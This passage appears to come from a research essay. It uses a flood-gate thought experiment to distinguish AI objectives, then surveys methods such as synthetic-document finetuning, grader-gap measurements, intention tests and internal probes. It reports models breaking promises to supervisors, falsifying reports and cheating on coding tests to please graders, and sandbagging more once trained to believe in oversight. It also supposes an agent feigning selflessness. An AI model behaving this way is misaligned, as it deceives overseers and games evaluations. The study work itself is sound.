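| Sacrifice against orders | Close | Leave | Yes | Leave | Close | Leave | Leave | Close |
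| Harmful sacrifice on orders | Leave | Leave | Yes | Close | Leave | Leave | Close | Close |
| False picture | Leave | Close | No | Leave | Leave | Close | Leave | Close |
| Everything favours leaving | Leave | Leave | Yes | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave | Close |

The ordinary sacrifice, which people usually discuss, rules out only the controller that counts houses seen. The next two conditions would be enough to separate all four controllers. In the first, closing the gate is against orders, and in the second, closing it does harm. The controller that counts houses saved closes the gate only in the first, and the obedient controller closes it only in the second. The controller that counts houses seen refuses in both, and the one that values closing the gate closes it in both.

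Real agents are unlikely to be so pure or consistent, which is a reason to run all sixteen conditions on many copies. The experimenter can then compare how often the controller closes the gate in the eight conditions where closing it saves more houses with how often it does so in the eight where closing it saves fewer. The other three factors are balanced between the two groups, so a difference must come from the real result, or at least from what the controller believes about it. We don't need to know how the controller values its own death to make this comparison, because closing the gate ends the controller equally often in both groups.

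Some mixed objectives can be detected only by looking at combinations of factors. Suppose a controller counts a house only if the house is saved and the controller sees that it was. Whether closing the gate would really save houses affects its choice when it will survive, but it never closes the gate when doing so would end it. An experimenter who looked only at averages could mistake it for a controller that cares weakly about saving houses.

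The design can't separate a controller that receives a reward for issuing the command to close, a mechanical version of warm glow, from one that values the act itself, because both would close the gate in all sixteen conditions. Withholding the reward in half the runs, and telling the controller when it is withheld, would separate them. Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs use the same approach on a smaller scale, changing one factor at a time.

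### Changing a belief without sending a percept

After all sixteen conditions, the only remaining rival is the function $V$, the expected number of houses saved given the controller's history. If the prior stays fixed, new messages to the controller can't distinguish $V$ from a count of houses saved, because they only extend that history.

An engineer with access to the controller's memory could also lower its estimate of the chance that the gate holds from 90% to 30%, without leaving any trace in its history. By the new estimate, the controller would save 30 houses on average if it closed the gate fully and ended itself, and still save 40 if it closed the gate partway. A controller that counts houses saved would switch to closing the gate partway. A controller with a fixed $V$ would still assign 90 to "closed the gate, then nothing" and 40 to the other history, so it would close the gate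 fully and end itself.

A single fixed function of history therefore predicts no change, while a world-based objective predicts one. The function has to be fixed because a controller that rebuilt $V$ from its current beliefs whenever they changed would be estimating houses in the world, and there would be little difference between the two explanations.

The altered belief must also concern something the controller will never perceive. A controller with a fixed $V$ still uses beliefs to predict which history each action will lead to, so it might choose differently if the engineer changed its belief about what the camera would show. A belief about whether the gate will hold after the controller has ended works well for the experiment, because what happens to the gate then makes no difference to the controller's history.

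The obedient controller and the one that values closing the gate should also ignore the change. But a percept-based controller that wanted to spend its last minute believing the town was safe should respond to it, because closing the gate would be less comforting once it expected the gate to fail. To check for this, the experimenter could offer to install the belief that the town is safe while leaving the gate open, much like the pill that makes you think your dying friend is well. A controller that wanted only the comfort should take the offer.

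### Installing beliefs in language models

Engineers can't directly edit a language model's belief about a flood gate. The closest practical method is *synthetic document finetuning*, which continues a model's training on invented articles, textbooks and memos that treat some claim as true. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses this method to study a similar problem. When an automated grader scores a model's work during training and rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants the grader's approval behaves the same way as one that wants to do what the developers intend.

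Installing one belief isn't enough to separate the remaining explanations. A model that learns the grader likes a certain coding style may adopt it because it has inferred that users like that style too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls this *belief transfer*. In one case it describes, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

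Højmark and colleagues therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite pairs of beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another authority $D$ prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, they swap preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the copies produce $f$:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A model that follows the grader produces $f$ more often in the first copy, so its gap is positive. The documents describe only what each authority prefers, not how models respond, because a model that read about those responses could imitate them.

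To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether it could identify each model's target. On short Python tasks, the gap favoured the right authority every time. On three other kinds of coding task, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, which the researchers attribute to weak training.

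The researchers then tested checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its work.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each condition, the model also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded, and the results were similar on a second task, about falsifying reports. The method also detected models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for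 a cheating version of Kimi K2.5.

The rising trend in o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results were reliable. If a new model shows no gap, we can't easily tell whether it ignores the grader or didn't adopt the belief. Finetuning could also change other things about the model, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the original and finetuned versions broadly on unrelated tasks.

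Testing whose wishes a model follows doesn't show whether it values outcomes or its own experience of them. A model that seeks a high grade may want to see the grade or just want it recorded. It may also want approval only to avoid being modified, and the method doesn't separate that motive from wanting approval for its own sake. A model that sides with its developers may care about what they want to achieve or only about pleasing them.

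The design would still apply to the flood gate. One copy of a language-model controller could learn from documents that gates of this make hold after they lose power, and another copy could learn that they buckle. Both sets of documents should also make clear that the operators want the gate closed. Otherwise, the copy that expects the gate to buckle might infer that the operators want it left open, and an obedient controller would look as if it cared about the houses.

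### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another kind of test checks whether an agent would still act if the result were going to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses this idea to define intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so she intended the growth. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still have a reason to light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it.

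Suppose the controller prefers closing the gate fully and ending, which saves 90 houses on average, to closing it partway, which saves 40. Now add a backup barrier that will save exactly the houses that full closure would have saved. Closing the gate partway is then also worth 90 to a controller that values the number of houses saved, so by this definition it intended to save them. The barrier makes no difference to a controller that wants to obey an order to close the gate fully, or to one that values full closure itself.

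The test can also detect whether the controller wants to end itself. The experimenter guarantees that the controller will end no matter which option it takes, and changes nothing else. If closing the gate partway then becomes just as good to the controller as closing it fully, it was closing the gate fully in order to end itself, like the simulated cars that crashed to escape their penalties.

Agents often act for several reasons at once. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction, and who wouldn't give for any one of these alone. Their definition handles this by looking for the smallest set of outcomes that, guaranteed together, would make another action as good. Suppose the controller counts one point per house and 50 for obeying an order to close the gate fully, and loses 30 for ending:

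| What closing the gate partway also guarantees | Value of closing it partway | Value of closing it fully |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 90 + 50 − 30 = 110 |
| The houses | 90 | 110 |
| Credit for obeying | 90 | 110 |
| Both | 140 | 110 |

An experimenter who guaranteed only the houses would see the controller end itself anyway and might conclude that it didn't care about the houses, even though it wouldn't have ended itself without them. Emptying the town to see whether the controller still closes the gate has the same weakness.

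Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's utility function. The observer fixes an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this version agrees with the original if the agent always responds optimally to such interventions and changes its behaviour only for a strictly better result. They apply it to an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running right, so getting the coin could not fully explain why it ran that way.

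With language models, the sentence that guarantees the outcome can change more than the model's belief about that outcome. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, naming the explosive, GPT-4 refused. If we apply the test literally, GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make it. More plausibly, the extra sentence made GPT-4 notice what it was translating, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, telling a controller that the town is already safe could suggest to it that its operators want it to stay on, or that the flood is a test.

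In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test of whether an agent values a result for its own sake or only for what it leads to. They define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the test, they cut off the result's further effects, make sure the agent knows, and see whether it still responds to changes in how the result comes about. In their example, a mouse crosses slippery ice to reach some cheese. The mouse responds to how slippery the ice is, but it would stop responding if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, which shows that its position mattered only as a means.

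In the flood gate example, the gate affects the houses, the houses affect what the picture shows, and the picture determines the controller's reward. A choice that ends the controller prevents it from ever receiving the picture. If its choice still depends on the chance that the gate will hold, the houses matter to it for some reason other than what it will see. The test must also rule out any other reward that depends on the houses. If a central computer records a reward for each house after the controller has ended, the controller could be acting for that record.

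The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues note that if the model leaves out what an agent values, their procedure may wrongly identify a cause of it instead. For example, if the controller cares about the people in the houses but the model includes only the houses, the procedure will identify the houses as what the controller values. Their definition also treats most trained reinforcement learning policies as non-agents, because a frozen policy can't adapt to a change in what its actions do. The training process can adapt, so they often count the policy and its training together as the agent. To test such a system, the experimenter would have to retrain the policy with the chain cut.

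### Copies, display and beliefs that may not be held

A controller that has ended can't face a second condition, so experimenters must either ask for a complete ranking before carrying out one choice or use copies. Copies are in some ways better subjects than people, because they can start from exactly the same state. The number needed depends on the design. An experimenter needs about 200 copies in each condition for a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between closing rates of 90% and 80%, but only about ten for rates of 70% and 5%. However, a copy that knows about the others may not regard its own ending as the end of its percepts, so using copies can weaken the premise the experiment is supposed to test.

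An agent might also make its choice to look selfless. A purely percept-based agent gains nothing from a good reputation after its last percept, so it has a reason to pretend only if it doubts that it will end or expects to continue in other copies. But an agent that wanted its successors to have more power, for example, could accept death so that people would trust those successors. Its objective would be world-based, but it would only seem to have acted out of concern for the town.

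Models in tests of reward-seeking sometimes reason about what the grader wants. Højmark and colleagues quote one model that decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that, and another that took the grader's stated preference for a trap. A belief instilled through training is harder to recognise as part of a test than a sentence in the prompt. *Propensities Please* (2026) reports that training a model to hold a belief about oversight raised its rate of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance, from 47% to 86% across six versions of a scenario. The model never sandbagged in a plain condition, before or after the training, so the training had not made it underperform generally. An experimenter could use the same method to teach one copy of the controller that people will study its choice and another that nobody ever will. If only the first copy sacrifices itself,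 it probably did so to impress the people it expected to study its choice.

These experiments work only if the model believes the claims they install. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) judge an installed belief by whether the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it does real knowledge. Claims placed in a prompt affected related tasks, but the model often abandoned them when another model argued against them. Document finetuning worked much better, except with claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For the flood gate, a claim that a certain hinge fails in cold water is therefore a better choice than a claim that water flows uphill.

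An agent can also adopt a belief without it having the effect the experimenter wanted. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating for reward as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped this would stop later training on such cheating from making the model misbehave more widely, but it did not.

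The beliefs that matter most here are about the agent's own situation, such as "Closing the gate will end you", and they are the hardest to confirm. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model to treat any claim in a marked part of its prompt as something it knew. The share of answers that acted on an unfamiliar false claim rose from 9% to 86% as they increased the number of training claims to 10,000. But they don't say that their model believes claims about its own situation, because its behaviour can't show whether it believes such a claim or just goes along with it.

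### Evidence from inside the system

Researchers can look for disbelief in a model's internal activity. Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activity in the middle of a network into the words it points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words appeared often when the original model processed a false claim from its prompt. After the special training, the model processed such claims much as it did true ones. An experimenter could use the same method while the controller reads that it will end. If words like "test" or "pretend" appeared, its acceptance would be weak evidence of what it values.

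An internal test that finds no sign of disbelief is weaker evidence than one that does. Slocum and colleagues trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. The probe classified many claims given in prompts as true, even though the model gave up those beliefs under pressure. A stricter probe could still pick out most of the false claims that finetuning had installed, but this didn't prove that the model disbelieved them. The probe may have detected something else about the invented documents used for finetuning, such as how often they expressed surprise.

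Training can also make the evidence less reliable. Sutradhar and Roger rewarded some models for using a claim without mentioning the prompt, and they warn that this could teach a model to hide where the claim came from without strengthening its belief in the claim. A model's written reasoning may also omit something the model is aware of. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one.

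Changing the internal activity gives stronger evidence than reading it. According to the same paper, Anthropic found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so the model had been using that representation. If researchers could find the flood-gate controller's estimate that the gate will hold, they could lower that estimate in one copy just before the choice and leave another copy alone. The two copies would have identical histories, so if $V$ is fixed, both should make the same choice. If the controller counts houses saved, the altered copy should close the gate only partway. To interpret a difference, the researchers would need to know that they had changed only the estimate. In a large network, the same activity may also affect how the model understands its orders, or how comforting it finds the thought of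 a dry town.
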